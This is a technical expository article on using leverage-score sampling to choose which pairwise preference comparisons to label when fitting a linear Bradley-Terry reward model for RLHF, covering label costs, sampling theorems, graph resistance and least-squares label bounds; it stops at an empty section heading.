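# Leverage-score sampling for choosing which preference comparisons to label in a linear reward model

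## Preference comparisons and the linear reward model

Leverage-score sampling is a method from randomized linear algebra for picking a small number of rows from a large data matrix, favoring rows that point in directions few other rows do. With preference data, it can be used to choose which pairs of responses to pay people to compare. For each pair, a person says which response is better. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each response a numerical score. They then train a language model or a robot to produce responses that score highly. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

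A *comparison*, or query, is a pair of responses shown to a person, who gives it one label. The *pool* holds n unlabelled comparisons, and the developer has the budget to label m of them.

### Why comparisons, and what one costs

Generated text has no built-in score, unlike a game of Go, which ends in a win or a loss. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem whose reward function is missing and has to be supplied from data. One source of such data is ideal answers written by people. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that judging answers is easier than writing them, and that common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep absolute ratings as side information. Comparisons also tend to be more consistent from person to person than absolute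 ratings. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, cite evidence from medicine and from film and music recommendation that experts agree more often on which of two cases ranks higher than on an absolute verdict. Developers usually reduce each comparison to a single bit before training, even when annotators answer on an eight-point scale.

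Published prices for a preference label vary considerably. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate roughly 1.30 to 1.55 dollars per human preference sample. They divided the at least 60,000 dollars that an earlier project spent on crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it produced, so the figure covers only labour and rests on one project from 2022. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, estimates 0.10 to 0.70 dollars per pair, for between ten seconds and five minutes of work. Orders are large, and Lambert puts a smaller commercial contract at about 500,000 dollars.

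Using a language model as the judge is far cheaper than human labelling. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per synthetic sample, including the cost of generating the conversation, and on helpfulness the synthetic data matched or beat the human data at every budget where they tried both. Human data did better only at 13,000 dollars, and then for only two of three base models. A selection rule that halves the number of human labels would still leave most of that price gap, so it is best suited to cases where a developer needs human judgement anyway. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where a single label may require expert knowledge.

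### From two responses to a logistic regression

A *feature map* φ turns a prompt s and a response a into a vector of d numbers. In a *linear reward model* the reward is the inner product of this vector with a weight vector θ. Suppose comparison i sets responses a_i and b_i to the prompt s_i against each other. Subtracting one feature vector from the other gives the *difference vector*

$$x_i = \phi(s_i, a_i) - \phi(s_i, b_i),$$

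and the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, says that a person picks the first response with probability

$$P(y_i = 1) = \sigma(x_i \cdot \theta), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

Suppose the model has two features, the number of correct statements and the length in hundreds of words, with weights θ = (1, −0.5). If one response has two more correct statements and 200 more words than the other, the difference vector is x = (2, 2) and the first response has a reward advantage of 2 − 1 = 1. The model predicts that it will be chosen 73 percent of the time. With an advantage of 3 the probability would be 95 percent, and with an advantage of 0 it would be 50 percent. The difference vectors of the whole pool form the rows of the data matrix X, which has n rows and d columns.

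Fitting means finding the θ under which the observed labels are most probable, the *maximum likelihood* estimate. Equivalently, it minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \Big[ y_i \log \sigma(x_i \cdot \theta) + (1 - y_i) \log\big(1 - \sigma(x_i \cdot \theta)\big) \Big],$$

where the sum runs over the labelled comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression with the difference vectors as inputs, except that it has no intercept. The reason is symmetry. Which response comes first is arbitrary, and swapping the two turns x into −x and y into 1 − y. Because σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), the loss stays the same. An intercept would break the symmetry: two identical responses would have x = 0 and yet odds other than even, which amounts to a taste for whichever response stands on the left.

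The loss is convex, so standard solvers find its minimum when one exists. But if some θ ranks every labelled pair correctly, making θ longer always improves the fit, so there is no finite minimum. This happens easily with few labels and many features. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by capping the length of θ.

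### What comparisons cannot reveal

Labels carry information about differences in reward and about nothing else. Add 100 to every reward and all the probabilities stay where they were, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model's raw score as a proxy and not as an absolute utility. A feature that depends only on the prompt disappears in the same way, since it takes equal values for both responses and cancels in x. (It survives if annotators compare responses to different prompts, a possibility that the set-up of *Reviving The Classics* (2025) allows.)

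If Xv = 0 for some nonzero vector v, then θ and θ + v predict the same probability for every comparison in the pool, so no number of labels can distinguish them. We need a convention to choose one, and Das and colleagues require the entries of θ to sum to zero. This works in the classical case, where each feature marks one item and the comparisons link all the items, because the only ambiguity is a constant added to every weight. With general features, the ambiguous directions are all the vectors v with Xv = 0, and the sum of the weights has no special connection to them.

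Noisy labels contain information about the length of θ, because doubling θ makes choices more predictable. But only the sign of x · θ determines which response ranks higher, so Kadıoğlu and colleagues try to recover θ only up to a positive multiple.

### Where linear models come from

In robotics, engineers write the features by hand. In *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024), a typical case, the features are known parameters of the handshake motion, and the user's choices between pairs of handshakes determine the weights. In such cases d is small and the linear model is a deliberate choice. The main weakness is the feature list, which stays fixed during learning and can be hard to design well, according to *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021).

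For a language model, φ is the vector, or *embedding*, that a pretrained network produces from a prompt and response after its last layer is removed. The weights θ form a new output layer that produces a single number. The dimension is much larger than in robotics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), lists 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The reward model is linear only while the pretrained layers stay frozen. Developers often train all the layers together instead, so the features change as labels come in.

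*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) provides one data point on how freezing affects accuracy. In its test, a linear reward model picked the preferred response in 66 percent of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, against 62 percent for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. This result supports using a linear model, but GPT-2 is small and old, so the comparison doesn't show that a linear model would match a large fine-tuned one.

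### Fewer queries than what?

A claim to save labels needs a point of comparison, and the literature has three in circulation.

The weakest claim for a sampling method is that it needs fewer labels than labeling the whole pool would require. If a million comparisons have 768 features each, the labels are used to estimate 768 weights, and most new labels are redundant long before the millionth. Uniform sampling, which draws every comparison with equal probability, is often enough to achieve this saving.

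A stronger claim is that a method needs fewer labels than uniform sampling. Das and colleagues construct a pool of N prompts, with two responses each, on which uniform sampling does badly. The difference vector is (1, 0) for all but one prompt, and (−1/2, √3/2) for the odd prompt. The true weights are θ = α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 for every prompt. A uniform sample much smaller than N will probably miss the odd prompt. If the first response also wins every labelled comparison, the best fit of length at most α is (α, 0), which ranks the odd pair the wrong way round. With N = 1,000, 20 labels and their choice of α (about 13.8), both happen with probability 0.96. A row's leverage score is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the row points where other rows do not. The odd row's score is exactly 1, and it can be computed from X before any comparison is labelled.

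The strongest claim for a sampling method is that it needs as few labels as any method could, which requires a proven lower bound on the number of labels. Zhao and Jun prove such a bound for ranking every pair in the pool correctly with high probability. Ignoring logarithmic factors and fixed constants, the leading term in their algorithm's label count is at most 1/(8κ) times the bound, where κ = σ(B)(1 − σ(B)) and B is the largest true reward difference in the pool. This factor is about 2.8 for B = 3 and about 51 for B = 6, so the guarantee is much stronger when every comparison in the pool is close than when some have nearly certain outcomes. A near-optimal method may also have no advantage over uniform sampling, because uniform sampling may itself be near-optimal when all rows in the pool are equally informative.

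### Weights, predictions or policy

The number of labels needed also depends on what should be accurate. One target is the weight vector, in which case the estimate should be close to θ. Another is prediction on the pool, in which case X times the estimate should be close to Xθ, or at least agree with it in sign. The developer's final goal is usually a good *policy*, a trained system whose responses have high true reward.

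A reward model can predict comparisons in the pool well and still have inaccurate weights if features move together. Suppose accuracy and politeness rise and fall together across the pool. The labels then give a good estimate of the sum of their weights but a poor estimate of the difference. This barely affects predictions on the pool, because few comparisons there depend on the difference. But training against the fitted reward can produce responses that are polite and false, and how the model scores those depends heavily on the difference.

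Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, quantify this for policies that a penalty keeps near a starting policy. A small error h in the weights causes a loss of about ½ hᵀGh, where G is the covariance of the features over the responses the policy might give, divided by the strength of the penalty. An error causes no loss if it lies in a direction along which those responses do not vary. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, uses the term "objective mismatch" for the general problem that developers train the reward model to classify preferences correctly and then use it for something else.

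The same learner can succeed or fail depending on the target. In the thousand-prompt example, the uniform learner ranks 999 pairs correctly, which is excellent for average prediction. Das and colleagues count it as a failure because they measure the policy by its worst prompt, where it loses 6.9 units of reward. Zhao and Jun object to this measure because it depends only on whether the policy finds the best response, so a reward model that confuses the second- and third-best responses can still get a perfect score.

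### Does any θ fit?

In a *well-specified* model, the labels follow the fitted model for some θ. Suppose three responses A, B and C to one prompt have true rewards 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, B to C 73 percent and A to C 88 percent. Someone who collects many labels on A against B and on B against C, but none on A against C, will still predict the 88 percent correctly. The choice of comparisons to label affects how precise the estimate is, but with enough labels it does not affect the answer.

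Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 percent of the time. No rewards can produce this cycle, since the three reward differences must add up to zero. With equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives every response the same reward and predicts probability 0.5 for each comparison. Without labels on the third pair, the fit predicts that A beats C with probability 0.84, though C wins 70 percent of the time. More labels on the first two pairs will not correct this error.

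An *agnostic* guarantee covers such cases because it requires no assumptions about how labels arise. It ensures a fit nearly as good as the best linear fit to the fully labelled pool. For the cycle, the best linear fit gives each outcome a probability of one half, so the guarantee holds but ensures little accuracy. A method that labels some comparisons more often than others generally has to reweight them in the fit for the guarantee to hold.

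A dataset falls in the second category if its preferences contain cycles or come from groups of people with conflicting tastes. Disagreement between annotators is not enough, because Bradley-Terry allows for noise. In the preference data behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models labeled about a quarter of the pairs as subjective. The paper places most of the cycles and conflicts in those pairs, but still fits Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation.

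### Choosing in advance or as labels arrive

*One-shot* selection fixes all m comparisons before any are labeled. *Adaptive* selection uses the labels collected so far to choose the next comparison, and it can need far fewer labels. Zhao and Jun consider d comparisons that each test a single weight, where one weight is a small ε and the rest equal 1. Annotators may label the same comparison repeatedly. A rule that always queries the most uncertain weight spreads its labels about evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. A rule that also accounts for how far each estimate is from zero soon stops querying the large weights and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. One-shot selection can't concentrate labels on the small weight in this way, because which weight is small isn't known in advance.

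Adaptive selection makes the annotator wait while the developer refits the model and searches the pool. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a robotics paper, chooses queries in batches for this reason. Commercial data collection imposes batches anyway. In the contracts Lambert describes, vendors deliver weekly over about six weeks, which leaves room for a handful of adjustments. Adaptive selection can also require extra labels. The confidence bound that Zhao and Jun rely on holds only if the choice of comparisons did not depend on the labels, so their algorithm ends by having every comparison from its main phase labelled a second time. Leverage scores depend on X alone, so a developer can compute them and send off the whole order before the first label comes back.

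## Leverage scores and how sampling by them preserves a data matrix

The *leverage score* of comparison i is

$$\tau_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^+ x_i .$$

The d by d matrix XᵀX is the sum of x_j x_jᵀ over the whole pool, so it measures how strongly the pool covers each direction of feature space. The sign ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists and otherwise inverts XᵀX only on the directions the pool covers. A row has a high score when it points in a direction the pool covers thinly. The scores are older than the sampling method. *Fast approximation of matrix coherence and statistical leverage* (Drineas, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues, 2011) traces them to regression diagnostics, where statisticians used them to find outliers.

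### What the score measures

Another formula for the same number is easier to interpret:

$$\tau_i = \max_{\theta} \frac{(x_i \cdot \theta)^2}{\|X\theta\|^2}, \qquad \|X\theta\|^2 = \sum_j (x_j \cdot \theta)^2 ,$$

where the maximum runs over all θ with Xθ ≠ 0. Take θ to be the difference between the weights of two reward models. Then x_j · θ is the amount by which the models disagree about the reward advantage in comparison j, and ‖Xθ‖² is their total squared disagreement over the pool. The leverage score is the largest share of this total that can fall on comparison i alone. If the score is 1, two reward models can agree on every other comparison in the pool and differ on this one, so only a label for comparison i can tell them apart. If it is 0.001, at least 99.9 percent of any squared disagreement lies elsewhere, and other labels can stand in for this one.

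To see that the formulas agree, let r be the rank of X, and choose an n by r matrix U whose columns are orthonormal and span the column space of X. Every vector Xθ then equals Uz for some z, and ‖Uz‖ = ‖z‖. If u_i is row i of U, the ratio becomes (u_i · z)²/‖z‖². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖u_i‖², with equality at z = u_i. The first formula also gives ‖u_i‖², because X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ = UUᵀ.

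No score exceeds 1, since (x_i · θ)² is one of the terms in the denominator. The sum of all the scores is the sum of the squared entries of U, to which each of the r columns contributes 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \tau_i = r = \operatorname{rank}(X) \le d .$$

So the scores divide a fixed total among the comparisons. In a pool of a million comparisons with 768 features, the average score is below 0.0008, and a comparison with a score of 0.1 stands at about 130 times the average. The division is uninformative when there are more features than comparisons. In that case the rows are usually linearly independent, so r = n and every score is 1. (Ridge leverage scores, a variant with a penalty on θ, are one way around this.)

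Swapping the two responses in a comparison turns x_i into −x_i. The minus signs cancel both in the formula for τ_i and in x_i x_iᵀ, the comparison's contribution to XᵀX, so every score in the pool stays the same. A developer can therefore compute the scores without knowing which response people prefer. The scores also do not depend on the units of the features. Counting length in words instead of hundreds of words multiplies one column of X by 100 and makes some difference vectors much longer, but the pseudoinverse offsets this, so the scores do not change.

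### A pool of length and harmfulness comparisons

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 comparisons with two features, length and harmfulness. In 990 of them the responses differ only in length, with difference vector (1, 0). In the other 10 they differ only in harmfulness, with difference vector (0, 1). Then

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 990 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

so each length comparison has score 1/990 and each harmfulness comparison has score 1/10. Each kind has a total of 1, and the grand total is 2, the rank of X. Sampling in proportion to the scores gives half of the draws to harmfulness, which makes up 1 percent of the pool.

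Twenty uniform draws have about an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of missing harmfulness entirely, in which case the labels contain no information about its weight. With twenty leverage draws, the chance is about one in a million (0.5²⁰). Reducing it below 1 percent takes seven leverage draws, compared with about 370 uniformly chosen comparisons even if none repeats.

The rare feature would get half of the draws whether it measured harmfulness or counted semicolons, because the calculation doesn't depend on the feature's importance. A garbled response whose features resemble nothing else in the pool can have a score near 1. This makes the scores useful for finding outliers, but it also means that some of a leverage-based labelling budget will go to such rows.

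### Drawing and reweighting

One common procedure draws m times with replacement, picking comparison i with probability q_i = τ_i/r each time. Every draw of comparison i adds the row x_i/√(m q_i) to a smaller matrix X̃. The division compensates for the unequal odds, as the expected value of ‖X̃θ‖² shows:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde X \theta\|^2 = m \sum_i q_i \, \frac{(x_i \cdot \theta)^2}{m\, q_i} = \|X\theta\|^2 .$$

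In the example with m = 20, a harmfulness comparison has q = 0.05, so its square gets weight 1/(20 × 0.05) = 1. A length comparison has q = 1/1,980, so its square gets weight 99. If ten draws fall on each kind, the weighted totals are 10 × 99 = 990 for length and 10 × 1 = 10 for harmfulness, the same as in the full pool. If twelve fall on length and eight on harmfulness, the totals are 1,188 and 8, each off by 20 percent. Without the weights, the sample would resemble a pool in which half the comparisons concern harmfulness.

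Uniform sampling also has the right expected value, with a weight of 50 on each of its 20 draws. But that total comes out as 50 instead of 10 if the sample has one harmfulness comparison, and as 0 if it has none.

Drawing with replacement produces repeats. Twenty leverage draws reach only about 6.4 different harmfulness comparisons on average, so the developer either counts some labels twice or asks a second annotator. *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling* (Shimizu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes Bernoulli sampling, which avoids repeats. It includes each comparison independently with probability p_i = min(1, cτ_i) and divides its row by √p_i. The constant c sets the expected number of labels, which is at most cr. In the example, c = 10 always includes all ten harmfulness comparisons and includes about ten of the 990 length comparisons, for an average of 20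 labels.

### The subspace embedding theorem

A correct average over many samples is little comfort to a developer who draws only one. The following theorem covers the single sample. Let ε and δ lie between 0 and 1, and make

$$m \ge \frac{3d}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2d}{\delta}$$

leverage draws with replacement. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|X\theta\|^2 \;\le\; \|\tilde X\theta\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,\|X\theta\|^2 \quad \text{for every } \theta .$$

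A matrix X̃ with this property is a *subspace embedding* of X. For any two reward models, the total squared disagreement on the reweighted sample is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the total on the whole pool. The sample therefore covers every direction that the pool covers, since otherwise some θ would have ‖X̃θ‖ = 0 but ‖Xθ‖ > 0. The guarantee applies to sums of squares, and preserving sums of absolute values requires sampling by Lewis weights instead. The guarantee also concerns only X, so finding how many labels regression needs takes a separate argument.

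Sampling requires on the order of d log d/ε² draws regardless of the pool size n, so a pool of a billion comparisons needs no more draws than a pool of a million.

The constants in this bound vary between papers. For sampling without repeats, *Tight Sampling Bounds for Eigenvalue Approximation* (2024) has 2 log(d/δ) where the formula above has 3 ln(2d/δ), while *Sketching as a Tool for Numerical Linear Algebra* (2014) proves the theorem with a constant of 144. For the two-feature pool with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula above gives 144 draws, but counting the cases directly shows that 20 draws succeed 98.8 percent of the time. With 768 features, the formula gives about 110,000 draws at ε = 0.5 and 2.75 million at ε = 0.1. For a pool of a million comparisons, the theorem therefore supports a large saving at ε = 0.5 but none at ε = 0.1.

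### Why the theorem holds

For one fixed θ, ‖X̃θ‖² is a sum of independent random numbers, and the ordinary law of large numbers would do. The difficulty is that the theorem covers infinitely many θ at once. Substituting Uz for Xθ reduces them all to a single r by r matrix,

$$M = \sum_{\text{draws}} \frac{u_i u_i^\top}{m\, q_i},$$

and X̃ is a subspace embedding exactly when every eigenvalue of M lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The m terms of this sum are independent random matrices, and their expected total is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues all equal 1.

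A *matrix Chernoff bound* limits how far such a sum strays from its expectation, provided that no single term is large. The largest eigenvalue of the term for comparison i is ‖u_i‖²/(m q_i) = τ_i/(m q_i). Since q_i = τ_i/r, this equals r/m whichever comparison comes up. The bound then gives

$$P(\text{some eigenvalue of } M \text{ lies outside } [1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon]) \;\le\; 2r\, e^{-\varepsilon^2 m/(3r)} ,$$

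and setting the right side to δ and solving for m yields the theorem. Chen and Price (2019), in *Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification*, run the reasoning in the opposite direction. They look for the sampling distribution that makes the worst term as small as possible, and arrive at leverage scores because those make all the terms equally large.

Under uniform sampling q_i = 1/n, so the largest term has size nτ_max/m, where τ_max is the highest score in the pool. The theorem's formula therefore needs nτ_max in place of d, which is 100 instead of 2 in the two-feature pool. *Locally Approximating the Top Eigenvector of Bounded Entry Matrices* (2026) gives the matching condition that the uniform sampling rate must be high enough for the row with the highest score. The highest score is called the *coherence*, and *Quadrature Sampling of Parametric Models with Bi-fidelity Boosting*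 (2022) states that it ranges from d/n to 1. At d/n, all scores are equal and leverage sampling is the same as uniform sampling. At 1, some direction depends on a single comparison, as in the thousand-prompt pool of Das and colleagues, and a uniform sample is certain to include that comparison only if it includes every comparison.

A developer can compute the ratio nτ_max/d before buying any labels. If the ratio is near 1, leverage-score sampling has no advantage over uniform sampling. A high ratio is weaker evidence that leverage scores would help, because a single garbled response can make the ratio high.

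### Why the bound contains log d

The log d factor is unavoidable when the draws are independent. Suppose a pool contains many comparisons of each of d kinds, and the two responses in a comparison differ only in one feature, which is different for each kind. Each kind has a total leverage score of 1, so every draw is equally likely to land on any kind. A sample that misses a kind is not a subspace embedding, and collecting all d kinds is the coupon collector's problem, which takes about d log d draws on average.

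When j kinds are still missing, a draw finds a new one with probability j/d, and so it takes d/j draws on average. The expected total is

$$d\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1d\right) \approx d\,(\ln d + 0.58).$$

For d = 768 this is about 5,550 draws, although 768 well-chosen comparisons would cover every kind. Finding the last missing kind alone takes 768 draws on average.

The remedy is to make the draws depend on one another. Chen and Price do this with an algorithm that needs only on the order of d labels for regression with a fixed error factor. In early experiments by Shimizu and colleagues, however, it did no better than independent leverage sampling, apparently because of large constant factors. Their method, pivotal sampling, chooses between similar rows in pairs, so near neighbors rarely both enter the sample, while each row's probability of selection stays proportional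 to its leverage score. On regression problems from physics and engineering, it reached the same accuracy as independent sampling with up to 50 percent fewer samples. They prove that it avoids the log d factor when fitting polynomials in one variable, but their bound for general data still includes that factor.

### When every response has its own reward

The classical Bradley-Terry model has no features. Each of K responses has its own reward, θ lists the K rewards, and the difference vector for a against b has a 1 in position a, a −1 in position b and zeros elsewhere. The pool is then a graph in which responses are points and comparisons are edges, and XᵀX is the graph's *Laplacian* L. Each diagonal entry of L is the number of comparisons that involve one response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between two responses.

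Here, the leverage score of a comparison between responses a and b equals the *effective resistance* between them when every comparison is replaced by a one-ohm resistor. This is the voltage between a and b when a current of one ampere enters at a and leaves at b. *Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances* (Spielman and Srivastava, 2008) derives the formula x_iᵀ L⁺ x_i for it, which is also the formula for the leverage score. Extra routes from a to b lower the resistance, just as extra chains of comparisons between them add indirect evidence about their difference in reward. In a triangle of responses A, B and C, the direct edge from A to B has a resistance of one ohm and the detour through C has two, so the effective resistance is 2/3 of an ohm. Each of the three comparisons has this score, and the scores add up to 2, the rank of X. For any connected graph of K responses, the sum is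 K − 1, because adding a constant to all rewards changes no difference.

If a single comparison joins two parts of the graph, all of the current must pass through it, so its score is 1. The formula with the maximum gives the same answer, because raising every reward in one part by the same amount changes the reward difference only in the joining comparison. For example, two groups of ten responses might have all 45 pairs compared within each group and one comparison linking the groups. The 90 inner comparisons have score 1/5 each and the link has score 1, for a total of 19. With a budget of 45 labels, a uniform sample without replacement drops the link with probability 51 percent, leaving no label that relates the rewards in one group to those in the other. Forty-five leverage-score draws with replacement miss the link 9 percent of the time. Bernoulli sampling with the same expected number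 of labels always keeps it, since its cτ exceeds 1.

Effective resistance also governs how accurately labels determine a difference in reward. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove for well-connected graphs and a bounded range of rewards that the error for a pair with resistance R is at most of order

$$\sqrt{R \log K} + \frac{(\log K)^2}{\lambda_2},$$

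where λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, measures how well the whole graph hangs together. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, study graphs whose every edge receives k labels. For large k the relative error of their estimate shrinks like the square root of resistance over k, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better.

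Leverage scores measure how replaceable a comparison is within its pool, but not whether the pool is well designed. For example, K responses can be arranged in a line, with each compared to the next, or in a star, with one compared to all the others. Both graphs have K − 1 comparisons, and every comparison in them has score 1. Yet the largest resistance between two responses is K − 1 in the line and 2 in the star, so the star gives much better estimates.

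In language-model data, annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph has a separate component for each prompt. With two responses per prompt, each component is a single edge and every leverage score is 1, so the scores don't help choose which comparisons to label. A label for one prompt carries information about another only because the responses share features.

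### Computing the scores for a large pool

Computing exact leverage scores takes on the order of nd² operations. Researchers in randomized linear algebra treat this as a serious obstacle because they want to speed up a regression, and computing the exact scores takes as much work as solving it. With preference data, the labels are the main expense. For a million comparisons and 4,096 features, nd² is about 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, which is a small job for a modern graphics processor and a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run a language model over two million responses to get their features.

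Approximate scores are enough for larger pools. Drineas and colleagues multiply X by a random matrix to get a much shorter matrix with nearly the same XᵀX. They use it to find new coordinates in which the columns of X are nearly perpendicular, then estimate the squared length of each row in these coordinates with a second random projection. For a fixed relative error, this takes on the order of nd log n operations when n is much larger than d. By the theorem in *Sketching as a Tool for Numerical Linear Algebra*, doubling the number of draws restores the guarantee if every sampling probability is at least half of what the exact scores would give.

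*Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2014) proves that even a uniform sample can supply usable estimates of leverage scores. The method scores each row against the sample with that row added, which never underestimates the true score. Suppose 100 uniform draws from the two-feature pool all land on length comparisons. Each length comparison then gets an estimate of about 1/100. Each harmfulness comparison gets an estimate of 1, because it points in a direction that the sample lacks. Sampling by these estimates brings harmfulness comparisons back into the sample, but it takes up to ten times as many labels as sampling by the exact scores, because the estimates add up to about 20 instead of 2.

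## How many labels least squares needs

Label counts are best understood for least squares, so it helps to begin by treating each label as a number. In this section y_i is +1 if the person picks the first response in comparison i and −1 otherwise. Fitting the weights then means minimizing

$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 = \sum_i (x_i \cdot \theta - y_i)^2 .$$

The fitted value x_i · θ predicts the average label, which is 0.4 when the first response wins 70 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward advantage of u gives an average label of tanh(u/2). This is approximately u/2 for close comparisons (0.46 versus 0.5 at u = 1) but not for lopsided ones (0.91 versus 1.5 at u = 3). Least squares is therefore a rough substitute for the logistic loss, which has separate bounds.

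Let θ* be the best fit to the whole pool if every comparison had a label, and let z = y − Xθ* be its *residual*, the part of the labels that no linear model explains. The developer buys only m labels and computes a fit θ̃ from them. The aim is

$$\|X\tilde\theta - X\theta^*\|^2 \le \varepsilon\, \|z\|^2 ,$$

which by the Pythagorean theorem is the same as a total loss within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible. This is an agnostic guarantee, so it has to hold for any labels at all, including cyclic ones.

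### Why a faithful copy of X is not enough

If the residual z were zero, any sample that covers every direction of the pool would recover θ* exactly. When z is nonzero, even a perfect subspace embedding can lead to a bad fit. Suppose a pool has 1,000 comparisons and a single feature, with every x_i = 1, and that 700 labels would be +1 and 300 would be −1. The best fit is θ* = 0.4, with residuals of 0.6 and −1.4. Any 20 of these comparisons, each with weight 50, reproduce ‖Xθ‖² exactly. But if all 20 come from the 300 with label −1, the fit is −1, and the error can't be detected from X because all its rows are identical.

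To see what goes wrong in general, let w_i be the total weight that comparison i has in the sample, or zero if it is absent. In the orthonormal coordinates u_i of the previous section, the error of the fit is

$$X\tilde\theta - X\theta^* = U M^{-1} g, \qquad M = \sum_i w_i u_i u_i^\top, \qquad g = \sum_i w_i z_i u_i .$$

On the full pool, every w_i equals 1, and g is zero because the residual of a best fit is uncorrelated with every feature. In the one-feature pool, g is zero because 700 × 0.6 = 300 × 1.4. On a sample, g is generally not zero. Shimizu and colleagues prove separately that the eigenvalues of M lie between 1/2 and 3/2, which is the subspace embedding property, and that ‖g‖² is at most ε‖z‖². Together these bounds limit the squared error to 4ε‖z‖².

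Random selection controls g without any knowledge of the labels. Each draw adds a random term to g whose expected value is zero, and for independent draws the expected squares add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{\tau_i z_i^2}{q_i} = \frac{r}{m}\,\|z\|^2 \quad \text{when } q_i = \tau_i / r .$$

Leverage sampling treats all residuals alike because a comparison with a high score enters the sample more often but with a smaller weight each time. In the one-feature pool, r = 1 and ‖z‖² = 840, so 20 random labels give an expected squared error of 42, compared with a total squared signal of 160 (1,000 × 0.4²).

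### The bounds

The two parts of the proof have separate costs. Order d log d draws keep the eigenvalues of M in range, and order d/ε draws keep g small, so leverage sampling needs on the order of

$$d \log d + \frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

labels. The embedding theorem had 1/ε² in it, but regression needs an embedding of only fixed accuracy, however small ε is. In the tests of Shimizu and colleagues the hidden constant was modest. They fitted polynomials with 91 features to numerical simulations. Coming within 10 percent of the best possible loss took 814 to 924 labels with independent leverage sampling, where d/ε is 910.

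As in the embedding theorem, the pool size n appears nowhere in the bound. What does grow with n is the total error that the guarantee tolerates, since ‖z‖² is a sum over the pool. The average error per comparison stays fixed. A larger pool also represents future comparisons from the same source better, and Chen and Price prove that the number of labels need not rise with it. (Comparisons from a different source are another matter.)

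Chen and Price remove the logarithm, bringing the number of labels down to order d/ε. Their algorithm draws comparisons one at a time and keeps the eigenvalues of the running matrix between a lower and an upper limit, both of which rise with each draw. Before each draw, it recomputes the probabilities and weights based on how close each direction is to a limit. This avoids the many extra draws otherwise needed to cover the last missing direction, while keeping each choice partly random. If the finished sample still covers the pool badly, the algorithm starts again. A developer using ordinary leverage sampling can also check the sample and redraw it if necessary. This takes some computing time but no labels, because the eigenvalues of M depend only on X and the sampling weights.

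In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least on the order of d/ε labels. To prove this, Chen and Price take d kinds of comparison, give each kind a true value of +1 or −1, and add Gaussian noise with variance 1/ε to every observation. Each observation then carries at most ε/2 units of information. Recovering most of the d values takes at least 0.4d units, so it requires at least 0.8d/ε observations. Preference labels are not Gaussian, but a similar limit applies because the average label for each kind must be estimated from noisy labels of that kind.

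Musco, Musco and colleagues (2021) write in *Active Linear Regression for ℓp Norms and Beyond* that the least-squares case is fully understood and that the benefits of adaptive querying appear limited. This is consistent with Zhao and Jun's large reduction in labels from adaptive querying. They want the sign of every reward difference, so labels help most where the difference is near zero, whereas squared error counts a mistake of a given size equally everywhere.

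### Why the choice must be random

A deterministic rule with few labels cannot meet the agnostic guarantee, even if it produces a perfect subspace embedding. Anyone who knows the rule can put all of the residual on the comparisons it selects, as with the 20 misleading labels above. Deterministic methods can pick a good subset of order d/ε rows, but Chen and Price point out that these methods must first read all of y, so they save no labeling.

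Preference labels can defeat a selection rule by accident, even though nobody arranges them to do so. Suppose a developer labels the m comparisons with the highest leverage scores. These contain the most unusual responses in the pool, where a linear model is most likely to fit badly, so the model is fitted to the exceptions. Random sampling with reweighting also includes such comparisons, but on average it weights them in proportion to their share of the pool.

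A deterministic rule for choosing comparisons is dangerous because of systematic misfit, not because annotators are inconsistent. If the average label is exactly linear in the features and each label deviates from it independently, the deviations have mean zero on any subset chosen in advance, so a deterministic rule is safe. Statisticians developed optimal experimental design for this setting.

### What uniform sampling costs

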